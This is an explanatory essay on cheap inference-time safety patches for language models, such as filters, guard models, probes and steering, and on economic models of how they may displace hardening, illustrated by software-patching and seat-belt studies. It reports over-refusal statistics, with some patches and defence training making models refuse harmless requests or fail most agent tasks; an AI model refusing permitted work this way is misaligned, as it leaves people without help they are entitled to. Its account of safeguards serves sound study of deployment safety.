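# How cheap inference-time safety patches affect deployers' incentives and safety culture

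## What are inference-time safety patches, and what do they cost?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from training, which sets billions of internal numbers called weights. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. An inference-time safety patch is any measure that changes what an AI system takes in or puts out while it runs, without changing the weights. A typical example is a filter that blocks questions about making poisons. Companies sell many such patches as products called guardrails.

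The other way to make an AI product safer is hardening, which means working on the model itself: choosing its training data with care, training it to decline dangerous requests, or removing dangerous knowledge from it. To keep the two apart it helps to have a name for the model as it behaves with every outside filter, added instruction and monitor removed. That is the underlying model. (The commoner phrase "base model" often means a model before any fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that turn a predictor of text into an assistant.)

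A developer trains a model, and a deployer offers it to users. One company can be both, as DeepSeek was when it ran its R1 model behind its own filter. But many deployers are banks, shops or software firms that pay to use someone else's model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text.

Patches are attractive because they are quick to install and mostly cheap. But a company that can buy a filter for a few hundred dollars a month may see less reason to pay for a safer model or wait for one. How worrying this is depends partly on what patches do and what they really cost.

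### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a household-goods retailer runs a support chatbot on a rented model, and a customer asks which two cleaning products to mix for a stronger result. The question is innocent, but a careless answer could hurt someone, since mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025) use a similar case in *Safety Game* to show why safety and helpfulness conflict.

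*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) sorts patches by when they act relative to decoding, the stage when the model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pre-decoding patches work on the input. The simplest is a rule such as "never advise customers to combine cleaning products" in the system prompt, which is the text a deployer places before every conversation. URIAL, one of the methods in the survey, consists of one system prompt and three sample exchanges, and Pan and colleagues describe its results as comparable to fine-tuning. They also note that a handful of hand-written examples may not carry over to situations that nobody anticipated when writing them.

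A keyword filter compares the message with a list of forbidden words. If "ammonia" is on the list, the filter blocks the message from the customer in the example, but also one from a customer who wants a floor cleaner without ammonia. A guard model, which is a separate model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is acceptable, can make finer distinctions. A deployer can run one itself or send the text to a moderation API, a hosted service that returns scores for categories of harm. A guard model would probably allow the message in the example, because it contains nothing objectionable.

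If a check flags a message as possibly risky, a router can send it to a different model, perhaps a more cautious one. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that rents out many companies' models, includes a router that costs $1 per 1,000 requests. It chooses between larger and smaller models based on the prompt's complexity, but a deployer could build a similar router that uses a risk score.

The next stage is decoding. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token according to those scores. Steering methods change this computation. Some run the model with and without a safety instruction and amplify the difference between the two sets of scores. Others add a vector to the hidden states, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its scores, to make the reply more cautious.

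*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search instead, called InferenceGuard. The model writes several short continuations, and the system scores each one, keeps the best few and repeats. The system also tracks a safety budget *z*, which starts at a chosen limit *d*. After each token, the budget becomes (*z* − *c*)/γ, where *c* is that token's safety cost and γ is a discount factor. A continuation that uses up the budget gets a penalty so large that the search drops it.

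A probe reads the hidden states without changing them. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained one to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at the prompt's final token. Their probe has 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's eight billion. On the AEGIS 2.0 test set, it scored 83.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Llama Guard 3, a guard model several hundred times its size, scored 77.3. The probe's best result, 99 on WildJailbreak, deserves less weight because Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded prompts from that set and left out the harder, disguised ones.

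Post-decoding patches act once the reply is complete. An output filter, often the same guard model again, checks the text before the customer receives it, and can block the reply or have another model rewrite it. In the cleaning example, this is the first filter with anything harmful to find. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's system chooses among several candidate replies and a stock refusal, rather than passing or blocking a single reply. It has the model estimate how helpful and how risky each option is, then subtracts the refusal's scores from the others'. A small linear program finds the most helpful choice that keeps total risk under a set limit. If nothing qualifies, the customer gets the refusal. When the same guard model supplied the risk scores, this rule kept 81 more safe replies than the best simple cut-off.

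A cap on conversation length acts on the whole session, so it doesn't fit any of the three stages. The chatbot closes the conversation after, say, twenty messages and the customer has to start a new one, which cuts short the gradual persuasion that some attacks rely on.

The survey calls these methods "training-free" because nobody retrains the underlying model, but somebody has usually trained something else. OpenAI trained its moderation model on curated data, and in an earlier version, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the accuracy score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 (1 is perfect). Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built their guard by training small add-on modules for an eight-billion-parameter model. Even InferenceGuard, in the version that cannot score unfinished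 replies directly, needs a trained "critic" to predict whether a half-written reply will end up safe. The deployer avoids this work because someone else has done it once for many customers. Pan and colleagues also concede that the underlying model must be capable enough to respond to these methods and may need fine-tuning first.

### Who can patch and who can harden

A developer can use every measure described so far and can also harden the model. A deployer that runs, on its own machines, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) can in principle do the same. A company that rents a closed model cannot alter the weights, and it usually cannot read the hidden states or the full set of token scores, which rules out most in-decoding methods. It can still use the system prompt, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, routing and caps. Hosted guardrails suit such a company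 well. AWS, for example, lets a deployer combine several policies for prompts and replies and attach the result to any text or image model.

The line between having only an API and being able to train a model is not perfectly sharp. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh designed their method for firms that have only an API, but its standard form uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words YES and NO, which some APIs do not return. An outside guard model can supply the scores instead. AWS also rents out training as well as models. For $80 an hour, customers can fine-tune certain open-weight models on AWS servers with any scoring rule they supply.

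Still, most companies that rent a model have no means of hardening it through training, so a filter can't replace training they would otherwise have done. It could only make them less careful about which model they rent, or less inclined to press the developer for a better one. If cheap patches do reduce hardening, the reduction must happen mainly among developers and deployers of open-weight models, either directly or because their customers tolerate less hardened models.

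### Prices, delay, labour and false alarms

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. Google Cloud's Model Armor is free for the first two million tokens a month and costs $0.10 per million after that. AWS charges by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. Its content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 units, blocking topics that the deployer has banned costs another $0.15, and word lists are free. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also charges by blocks of up to 1,000 characters, at $0.38 per 1,000 blocks according to a cost-management guide from the firm Turbo360.

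These prices have fallen. In *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) announced Microsoft's service at $0.75 per 1,000 blocks, about twice the present rate. AWS cut its prices by 80% for content filters and 85% for banned topics (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024), which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00. However, a cheap service may not offer much protection. In Islam and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's free service scored 12 out of 100 on a benchmark where the better guard models scored close to 90.

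The drawback that users notice is delay. Khatri and colleagues calculate the waiting time with outside filters by adding the time taken by the input filter, the model, the output filter and two trips across the network. The output filter cannot finish until the model has finished writing. For guard models alone, they cite another team's measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. In their own tests, the probe ran in under a millisecond, alongside a model that typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its reply, and it needed no hardware of its own. Guard models that reason in words before giving a verdict are especially slow, but the delay is shrinking, as is the price. Islam and colleagues compressed one such model so that it ran 19.4 times faster on single requests, with about the same accuracy.

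Engineering time is harder to estimate. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, a tutorial for the software company Red Hat, Geada (2026) describes designing a guardrail, trying it by hand, and then running it against large public collections of risky prompts. The work continues after launch. AWS updates its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them. A hosted filter can also be shut down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Google's widely known toxicity scorer and offers no direct help with moving to another.

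Safety patches can also change the rate of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, and the effect varies enormously by method. Pan and colleagues measured this on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Without a patch, the model refused 5% of harmless questions and stopped 38% of adversarial attacks. A prompt-based patch raised the refusal rate to 16% and a post-decoding one raised it to 36%, while a steering method called SCANS lowered it to below 1% and stopped 98% of attacks. With SafeDecoding, the only fine-tuning method in the test, the model refused 54% of harmless questions. This is weak evidence about hardening in general, because SafeDecoding is something of a hybrid that fine-tunes a helper model and mixes its predictions in during decoding.

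Hardening also causes false alarms. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared both kinds of defence in models that reason before answering, and found that training, like patches, generally traded fewer successful attacks for more refusals, or the reverse, and seldom improved both. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports worse results for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Before defence training, the agents completed between 50.5% and 86.6% of their tasks. Afterwards, they completed between 1.0% and 80.4%, and still let 62–73% of attacks through. A fair comparison between a patch and hardening should therefore include hardening's side effects.

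The monetary cost of hardening is poorly documented. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh list labelled data, computing power and expert oversight among its expenses, and Ji and colleagues call the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, costly and prone to overfitting. Neither gives a figure. Computing costs can be modest for small projects. One of the training sets in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* holds only 1,000 examples, and a full day of fine-tuning at AWS's hourly rate costs $1,920. A frontier developer's programme, with its human raters and repeated rounds of testing, is much larger.

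### A million exchanges a month

To get a sense of proportion, suppose the retailer's chatbot handles a million exchanges a month, all in English text. Each exchange has a 200-character message and a 1,500-character reply, as in AWS's pricing example. At four characters per token, that is 50 tokens in and 375 out. Suppose also that each request carries 500 tokens of system prompt and earlier conversation, including 200 tokens of safety rules, and that the filters check only the new message and reply. The model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the introductory price in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. That price doubles in January 2027. The calculations use list prices and leave out discounts, caching and hidden reasoning tokens.

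| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model (Google Cloud) | 550m tokens in at $0.75 per million, 375m out at $3.75 | $1,819 |
| Safety rules in the system prompt (part of the line above) | 200m tokens at $0.75 per million | $150 |
| Moderation endpoint (OpenAI) | free, within rate limits | $0 |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | 423m tokens at $0.10 per million | $42 |
| Rented guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (AWS) | 1,475m tokens in at $0.07 per million, 200m out at $0.20 | $143 |
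| Content filters and banned topics (AWS) | 3m units at $0.30 per 1,000 | $900 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Turbo360) | 3m blocks at $0.38 per 1,000 | $1,140 |
| Writing four candidate replies instead of one | 1,125m extra tokens out at $3.75 per million | $4,219 |

The guard-model line assumes two calls per exchange, one to check the message and one to check the message and reply together, each with a 500-token written policy and 100 tokens of output.

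A filter costs this retailer between nothing and about 63% of what the model costs. The high percentages are partly due to the model's low price. With Claude Sonnet 5, at $3 and $15 per million tokens, the model's bill would be $7,275 and AWS's two filters would add 12%. The last line differs from the others because it covers methods that generate several replies and choose among them. These methods are called cheap because they need no training, but they multiply the running cost of the most expensive component, and the figure excludes the extra calls for scoring the candidates.

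The price list also omits what may be the larger costs. If setting up and testing the guardrail takes two weeks of one engineer's time at $100 an hour, that costs $8,000, or nearly nine months of AWS's filters. If the filter also wrongly blocks one exchange in a hundred, a fifth of those customers call instead, and each call costs $5 to answer, the retailer spends $10,000 a month on false alarms, eleven times the price of the filters. These inputs are guesses and will vary by firm, but the lesson about incentives holds for a wide range of values. A deployer who sees the monthly invoice but never measures the cost of false alarms will think the patch much cheaper than it is.

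A patch adds a small cost to every exchange for as long as the service runs, while hardening is mostly a one-time cost per model, spread over all later exchanges. At a billion exchanges a month, AWS's filters would cost $900,000 a month at list price, so a developer with that much traffic, unlike the retailer, has reason to look for something cheaper, such as a probe or a better-trained model.

### What the research papers promise

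Papers on these methods tend to open by criticising retraining. Pan and colleagues credit training-free methods with lower computing costs, less need for labelled data, compatibility with closed models and less damage to what the model already knows. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call adapting safety measures to each new model "prohibitively expensive" for small firms, public bodies and organisations in developing countries. According to the lay summary of *Safety Game*, the method "lets anyone set their own safety standards on top of any AI system". This is a reasonable goal, since a firm that cannot retrain its model is better off with a safety layer than with none.

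Ji and colleagues make the strongest claim. Their title includes the phrase "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means safe with probability one, and they prove a theorem to that effect. The theorem applies to an optimal policy and a given measure of safety cost, but the working system only approximates that policy. In their tests, it kept 91% of replies within the safety budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which its makers had already trained for safety. Two models are a small sample, but the patch did better on the one with safety training, and a deployer who skipped that training because of the title would have ended up with the 91% result.

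None of the three papers' impact statements discusses a deployer who relies on the patch in place of a safer model. Ji and colleagues mention adversarial manipulation and bias, count the saving on retraining as a benefit, and anticipate no unethical applications. Khatri and colleagues warn about biased and overly restrictive filtering. Pan and colleagues say that their work is purely methodological and so will have no negative social impact. Authors often write these statements as a formality, so the omission is only weak evidence of what they believe, and it isn't evidence of what deployers do.

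*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) is an exception. It presents a ready-made add-on that deployers can attach to fine-tuned open-weight models without new training. The paper warns that this convenience does not make the add-on sufficient for high-risk releases. Where compliance matters, it requires deployers to measure safety with and without the add-on before deciding whether to release the model. It calls attaching the add-on without measuring safety a "low-assurance shortcut", and says that a large remaining risk may justify retraining the model or withholding it.

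That advice assumes a deployer who could do more and is tempted not to. How common such deployers are and how much harm they do are empirical questions. Do cheap patches lead companies to harden their models less than they otherwise would? If so, are users worse off, or does a less hardened model with good filters protect them just as well?

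## What does economics predict when a safety patch is cheap?

Suppose a developer has planned three months of safety training for a new model, then finds that a nearly free filter blocks most dangerous requests. The developer might cut the training to one month. This is substitution, which means spending less on hardening because a patch is available. The developer might also launch a model it would otherwise have held back, or launch it sooner, because the filter makes the launch acceptable. We can call this a release effect. Or the developer might let the model do riskier things, such as answering medical questions or issuing refunds, because the filter makes the danger seem smaller. Economists call this risk compensation and have argued about it for fifty years, mostly over seat belts.

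A firm can respond in any of these ways without being careless or acting in bad faith. Firms that compare costs sensibly will often do so, and sometimes everyone is better off. Users are concerned with residual risk, the risk that remains after both hardening and patching, and substitution can raise or lower it.

### A deployer with a free filter

A toy model, made up here for illustration, shows when residual risk rises and when it falls. Its numbers are not estimates of any real product.

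Take a deployer that is able to harden its model, and let *p* be the number of serious failures to expect in a year if it does nothing. The deployer chooses a level of hardening *h* between 0 and 1, which is the share of those failures that hardening removes. Hardening costs (*k*/2)*h*², so the first improvements are cheap and each further one costs more. A free filter then stops a share *f* of the failures that remain. Residual risk is

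*p*(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

Each failure does damage *L*. The deployer bears only a part λ of this, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, and the rest falls on other people. The deployer's total cost is therefore

(*k*/2)*h*² + λ*pL*(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

A little more hardening costs *kh* per unit and saves λ*pL*(1 − *f*) per unit. The deployer does best where the two are equal, which gives

*h* = *a*(1 − *f*), where *a* = λ*pL*/*k*

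The number *a* is the level of hardening the deployer would choose with no filter (the formula holds when *a* is at most 1). A filter reduces hardening because it catches some of the failures that hardening would prevent, so each unit of hardening prevents less damage.

Suppose *a* = 0.6. With no filter, the deployer chooses *h* = 0.6 and residual risk is 0.40*p*. If a filter stops a fifth of failures, hardening falls to 0.48 and residual risk rises to 0.416*p*. If it stops half of failures, hardening falls to 0.30, but residual risk is only 0.35*p*. In this example, a filter raises residual risk if it stops less than a third of failures (*f* < 1/3) and lowers it if it stops more.

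The increase is small in this example, at most 4%, which occurs with a filter of *f* = 1/6. But it would be much larger for a deployer with more reason to be careful. With *a* = 0.9, residual risk is 0.10*p* without a filter. A filter that stops half of failures, which lowered risk before, now nearly triples it to 0.275*p*, and a filter has to stop about 89% of failures to break even. The general break-even is *f* = 2 − 1/*a*. This is negative when *a* is below one half, so any filter lowers the risk for such a deployer. In this model, then, cheap filters help the users of a company that would have done little hardening anyway, but harm the users of a company that would have done a lot, unless the filters are very strong.

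A rise in residual risk also doesn't necessarily make society worse off, because hardening uses resources that could go elsewhere. In the earlier example with *a* = 0.6 and a filter with *f* = 0.2, the deployer saves about 0.065*k* on hardening, while expected damage rises by 0.016*pL*. Since *pL* equals 0.6*k*/λ, the extra damage exceeds the saving only if the deployer bears less than about 15% of the harm (λ < 0.15). That may well be true of some harms from AI. If a chatbot helps a stranger make a poison, its deployer faces some bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, but the victims suffer far more.

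This analysis assumes that the deployer knows how good its filter is. If it believes *f* is 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, it hardens only 0.06 and leaves residual risk at 0.47*p*. That is worse than the 0.35*p* it would have reached with the right belief, and worse even than the 0.40*p* it would have reached with no filter. For this filter, any belief above two-thirds leaves the deployer's users worse off than having no filter. A deployer could easily make such a mistake, for example by taking the best score of Khatri and colleagues' probe as a forecast, which would mean planning for attackers who don't disguise their requests.

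### When the filter and the model miss the same things

The expression for residual risk implicitly assumes that the filter stops the same share of failures however much the deployer has hardened the model. This would be true if the filter and the hardening missed failures independently. The two other possibilities lead to very different behaviour.

One possibility is that the filter and the model fail on the same inputs. If hardening and the filter both stop the crudest harmful requests first, together they stop only as many as the better of the two would alone, and residual risk is *p*(1 − max(*h*, *f*)). The other possibility is that the filter catches only requests that the model misses. Then their contributions add up, and residual risk is *p*(1 − *h* − *f*) until it reaches zero. The table gives the deployer's best choice of hardening and the resulting residual risk for *a* = 0.6.

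| Share the filter stops | Independent misses | Same misses | Different misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.40*p* | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.40*p* | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.40*p* |
| 0.2 | *h* = 0.48, risk 0.416*p* | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.40*p* | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.20*p* |
| 1/3 | *h* = 0.40, risk 0.40*p* | *h* = 0, risk 0.67*p* | *h* = 0.60, risk 0.07*p* |
| 0.5 | *h* = 0.30, risk 0.35*p* | *h* = 0, risk 0.50*p* | *h* = 0.50, risk 0 |
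| 0.9 | *h* = 0.06, risk 0.094*p* | *h* = 0, risk 0.10*p* | *h* = 0.10, risk 0 |

The middle column is the worrying one. A weak filter makes no difference there, because the hardened model would have refused everything the filter stops. But once *f* passes 0.3, the deployer gives up hardening altogether. Training would have to duplicate the filter's coverage before it added any protection, and the added protection isn't worth the total cost. Risk then jumps from 0.40*p* to almost 0.70*p*, and the filter has to stop 60% of failures before risk falls back to 0.40*p*.

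A deployer that doesn't know about the overlap underestimates its residual risk. With a filter of *f* = 0.2, a deployer that assumes independence chooses a hardening level of 0.48 and expects a residual risk of 0.416*p*, but the actual risk is 0.52*p*.

In the last column there is hardly any substitution. The filter leaves the value of further hardening unchanged until there are no failures left to remove, so a cheap filter is simply a gain. This suggests that the price of a patch doesn't by itself determine how much hardening it displaces. Displacement also depends on how far the patch reduces the benefit of hardening, and therefore on how much the blind spots of the patch and the hardened model overlap. Guard models are usually language models themselves, so the overlap is probably substantial, but its size has to be measured.

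### Selling first and fixing later

Now suppose the deployer can choose not to release its product. With *a* = 0.6 and independent misses, hardening and the deployer's share of the damage together cost 0.42*k* without a filter and 0.255*k* with one that stops half of failures. If the product earns 0.30*k* before these costs, the deployer will release it only with the filter. The filter therefore raises the product's risk from zero to 0.35*p*, although it would lower the risk from 0.40*p* to 0.35*p* if the deployer released the product either way.

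That isn't necessarily bad, since users may benefit a lot from the product. If the deployer bears half of the damage, it makes a profit of 0.045*k* and other people bear the remaining 0.21*k*. The release is then worthwhile overall if users gain more than the difference, 0.165*k*.

Economists have studied the same question for ordinary software, where a "patch" is a repair that the vendor sends out after the sale. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a firm that chooses when to release a product with bugs in it and how much to invest in fixing them afterwards. A software fix costs the same whether ten people use the program or ten million, because copies are practically free once the vendor has written it. The larger the expected market, the more profitable it is to sell early and repair later, since the cost of the repair is spread over more customers. A car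 recall, by contrast, costs money for every car. Arora and colleagues find that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, and invests more in supporting it afterwards.

In the working-paper version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) also show that the two decisions reinforce each other. A firm that has invested more in its capacity to patch can enter the market earlier, which is a direct example of the release effect.

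Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is presumably because users get part of the benefit of an earlier release, and the monopolist considers only its own part. When two firms compete, they find that the one offering customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product is worse at first, but customers get to use it sooner and get better support. Early release of a flawed product can therefore be a sign that a market is working well.

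This result implies that releasing a product with known flaws isn't always premature. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to AI, though. First, the patches in the economic model repair the software itself, whereas a filter leaves the underlying AI model unchanged. Second, an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. Counting their losses would make the socially best release date later, possibly later than the date a monopolist would choose.

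Most AI products run on the vendor's servers, so *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) is more directly relevant. It compares a vendor that hosts its software with one whose customers install and run the program themselves. Choudhary and Zhang conclude that the hosting vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and later fixes a smaller proportion of them, yet makes a larger profit. They call this result surprising. The hosting vendor bears more of the cost when the program fails, which in the toy model above would be a higher λ, and there the vendor would respond by making a safer product.

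Unlike the toy deployer, their vendor also chooses its release date. Making a company pay for more of the damage will therefore not necessarily delay a release if the same arrangement makes releasing early more profitable. The findings on efficiency are less alarming. The hosted product ends up with more defects after patching than the installed one, but the number may still be below the socially efficient level, which would mean the vendor is fixing more than is worth fixing. As with the monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later*, behaviour that looks bad from outside could still err on the side of quality.

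### Pass marks

Companies often gain nothing from exceeding a required level of safety, whereas in the models so far every extra bit of safety is worth something to them. A regulator, a large customer or an internal release committee may set a pass mark, meaning a level of measured safety that is good enough, and offer no reward for exceeding it.

If the pass mark is a residual risk of 0.40*p*, a deployer that cares only about passing has to harden 0.6 without a filter. With a filter that independently stops a fifth of failures, it has to harden only 0.5. If the filter stops half, it has to harden 0.2, and if the filter stops 60%, it doesn't have to harden at all. Residual risk is 0.40*p* in every case, so the deployer uses the whole benefit of the filter to cut spending and users gain nothing. Users can even end up worse off if the filter performs better in the test than in use. If it stops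 half of failures in the test but only a fifth in use, the deployer will harden 0.2 and the real residual risk will be 0.64*p*.

When different companies make the model and the product, a pass mark for one can affect the efforts of the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this as a game between two firms. A generalist, G, builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist, D, adapts it to some use and raises its safety to β₁. (The paper's alternative names for the specialist include "fine-tuner" and "wrapper".) The final product earns revenue *r*β₁, so customers pay for safety, and G receives a share δ of the revenue. In the simplest version of the game, the two firms' payoffs are

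*U*_G = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

*U*_D = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Each firm pays only for its own contribution to safety, but both benefit from the total.

Suppose *c*₀ = *c*₁ = *r* = 1 and the revenue split δ is fixed at one half. Without regulation, D adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁ = 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives from G. G expects this and does best by investing δ*r*/2*c*₀ = 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

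If a regulator requires only D to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the product's existing 0.50, G can stop investing. D will still meet the requirement, because it earns 0.245 in revenue and pays 0.2401 for the work, which is slightly better than leaving the market. G's payoff rises to 0.245, since it keeps its half of the revenue and spends nothing on safety. Upstream investment falls from 0.25 to 0, final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and D loses almost all of its profit.

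Some other floors cause losses larger than 0.01. G prefers to invest nothing whenever half of the floor exceeds 0.1875, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A floor of 0.38 reduces final safety by almost a quarter, to 0.38. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, and floors above 0.50 raise safety, even though G still shirks. With a floor of 0.60, G invests only about 0.05 and D makes up the rest. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game, for every fixed split that gives both firms a share, some floor backfires. The range of such floors is narrower when G's share is small. At δ = 0.2, it runs only from 0.45 to 0.50.

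How much G shirks depends heavily on the split being fixed. In the paper's version of this example, the firms know about the floor when they bargain and choose the split that maximises their joint profit. G then gets 351/400 of the revenue and invests 0.245, barely less than before. Final safety is still 0.49. It is hard to say which version is closer to the AI industry. A retailer that rents a model at list price has little power to renegotiate, which supports the fixed-split version, but it pays by the token rather than with a share of its revenue.

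In this game, making the downstream add-on cheaper doesn't change G's investment, as long as the split stays fixed and there is no floor. G's best choice is δ*r*/2*c*₀, which doesn't depend on D's cost *c*₁. D adds more because adding is cheaper. The next table shows this for three values of *c*₁, and then shows what happens when D faces a floor of 0.49.

| Downstream cost *c*₁ | No floor: upstream investment | No floor: final safety | Floor of 0.49: upstream investment | Floor of 0.49: final safety |
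|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without a floor, a cheaper add-on brings only gains. With the floor, a fall in *c*₁ from 2 to 1 leaves final safety unchanged and removes all of G's remaining investment, because D can now reach the floor without help. So in this model, the floor drives substitution, not the lower cost alone. If *c*₁ drops below about 0.68, G invests again, because it earns more by sharing in a much safer product than by leaving D to barely meet the floor.

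A free filter reduces hardening in the toy model even with no pass mark, but a cheap add-on in this game does not. Here the firms' contributions add up, as they do when a filter and a model miss different things, so one firm's work never makes the other's less valuable. If their contributions overlapped, G would have a reason to cut back even without a regulator.

Laufer and colleagues also model the case where both firms invest in performance as well as safety. They find that when only D faces a floor, G invests in performance and leaves safety to D. This matches the worry that developers will rush to improve capability and leave their customers to add safety afterwards.

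A floor for both firms works much better. If G must reach 0.5 and D must reach 1 in the one-attribute game, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both firms prefer this arrangement, but without regulation neither could trust the other to keep to it, because each pays the full cost of its own effort and gets only half of the revenue. Regulation binds them both, which may be one reason why firms sometimes ask for it.

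Laufer and colleagues model regulation, so applying their results to filters is an inference. The inference seems fair when a deployer meets a requirement by adding a guardrail to a rented model, since D's contribution could be any measure that makes the final product safer. But the game assumes that revenue rises steadily with safety. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, G has little reason to invest in safety, so a minimum requirement would displace less investment.

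### Do protected people take more risks?

Substitution and release effects follow from firms comparing costs, whereas risk compensation is a claim about behaviour. It is best tested on driving, where there are decades of data. The argument is that drivers want to arrive both quickly and alive. If a seat belt makes a crash less deadly, speed becomes less dangerous to the driver, and some drivers will go faster.

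The effect is named after the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, whose *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) examined American road deaths after the government made safety equipment compulsory in the 1960s. The rules covered energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, as well as the seat belts people often describe as the subject of the study (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules, and found no benefit, because crashes had become less deadly but more frequent. He found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

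Critics soon challenged Peltzman's conclusion. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports an attempt to reconstruct his equations for deaths over time, which proved unstable and so useless for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted his conclusion with other research showing that seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation by drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, though the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, judged it large enough to matter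 but acknowledged that their estimates were imprecise.

In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the continuing debate is about the size of the response in particular cases.

That size is hard to measure because people don't put on seat belts at random. They buckle up when the roads are icy or the traffic is bad, which is also when more people die, so belts can look dangerous when they are not. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) separates the effect of belts from the effect of driving conditions by looking only at the changes in belt use that state laws produced. American states passed these laws at different times between 1984 and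 the mid-1990s, for reasons that had more to do with legislative calendars than with the number of deaths. The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by about 22 points where they could stop a driver for the belt alone.

Their test for risk compensation relies on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect these people, so it can affect them only by changing how drivers behave. If wearing a belt makes drivers more reckless, more pedestrians should die as belt use goes up.

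Using data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, Cohen and Einav estimated that a 1% increase in seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars by about 0.13%. They compared each state with itself over time and used belt laws to isolate changes in belt use. Without the second step, the estimated benefit was about half as large, and in a simple comparison of states, belts appeared to increase deaths. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They could also reproduce some earlier findings that drivers compensate for wearing belts by driving less carefully, but those findings disappeared when they accounted for the reasons people wear belts.

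They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. The gap may exist because the people who start wearing belts last differ from those who started first. The results for pedestrians don't support another explanation, that wearing belts makes people drive more recklessly.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt were again associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, and the main results again showed no rise in deaths among people outside cars. A few of their alternative calculations do show a rise. For example, when they weighted states by population, a move to stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths among people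 outside cars in three of four versions. Still, the most reasonable reading is that drivers compensate for seat belts only slightly, if at all, and much too little to cancel the belts' benefit.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) warn in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most studies of car safety use crash tests or police reports, neither of which can show whether protection changes how people drive. A crash test has no driver who could gain from going faster, and police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash. Comparisons across states, like those of Cohen and Einav, are more credible, but researchers can use them to answer fewer questions. The same problem is likely to arise with AI, because a filter's laboratory score doesn't measure how buying the filter will change its deployer's behavior.

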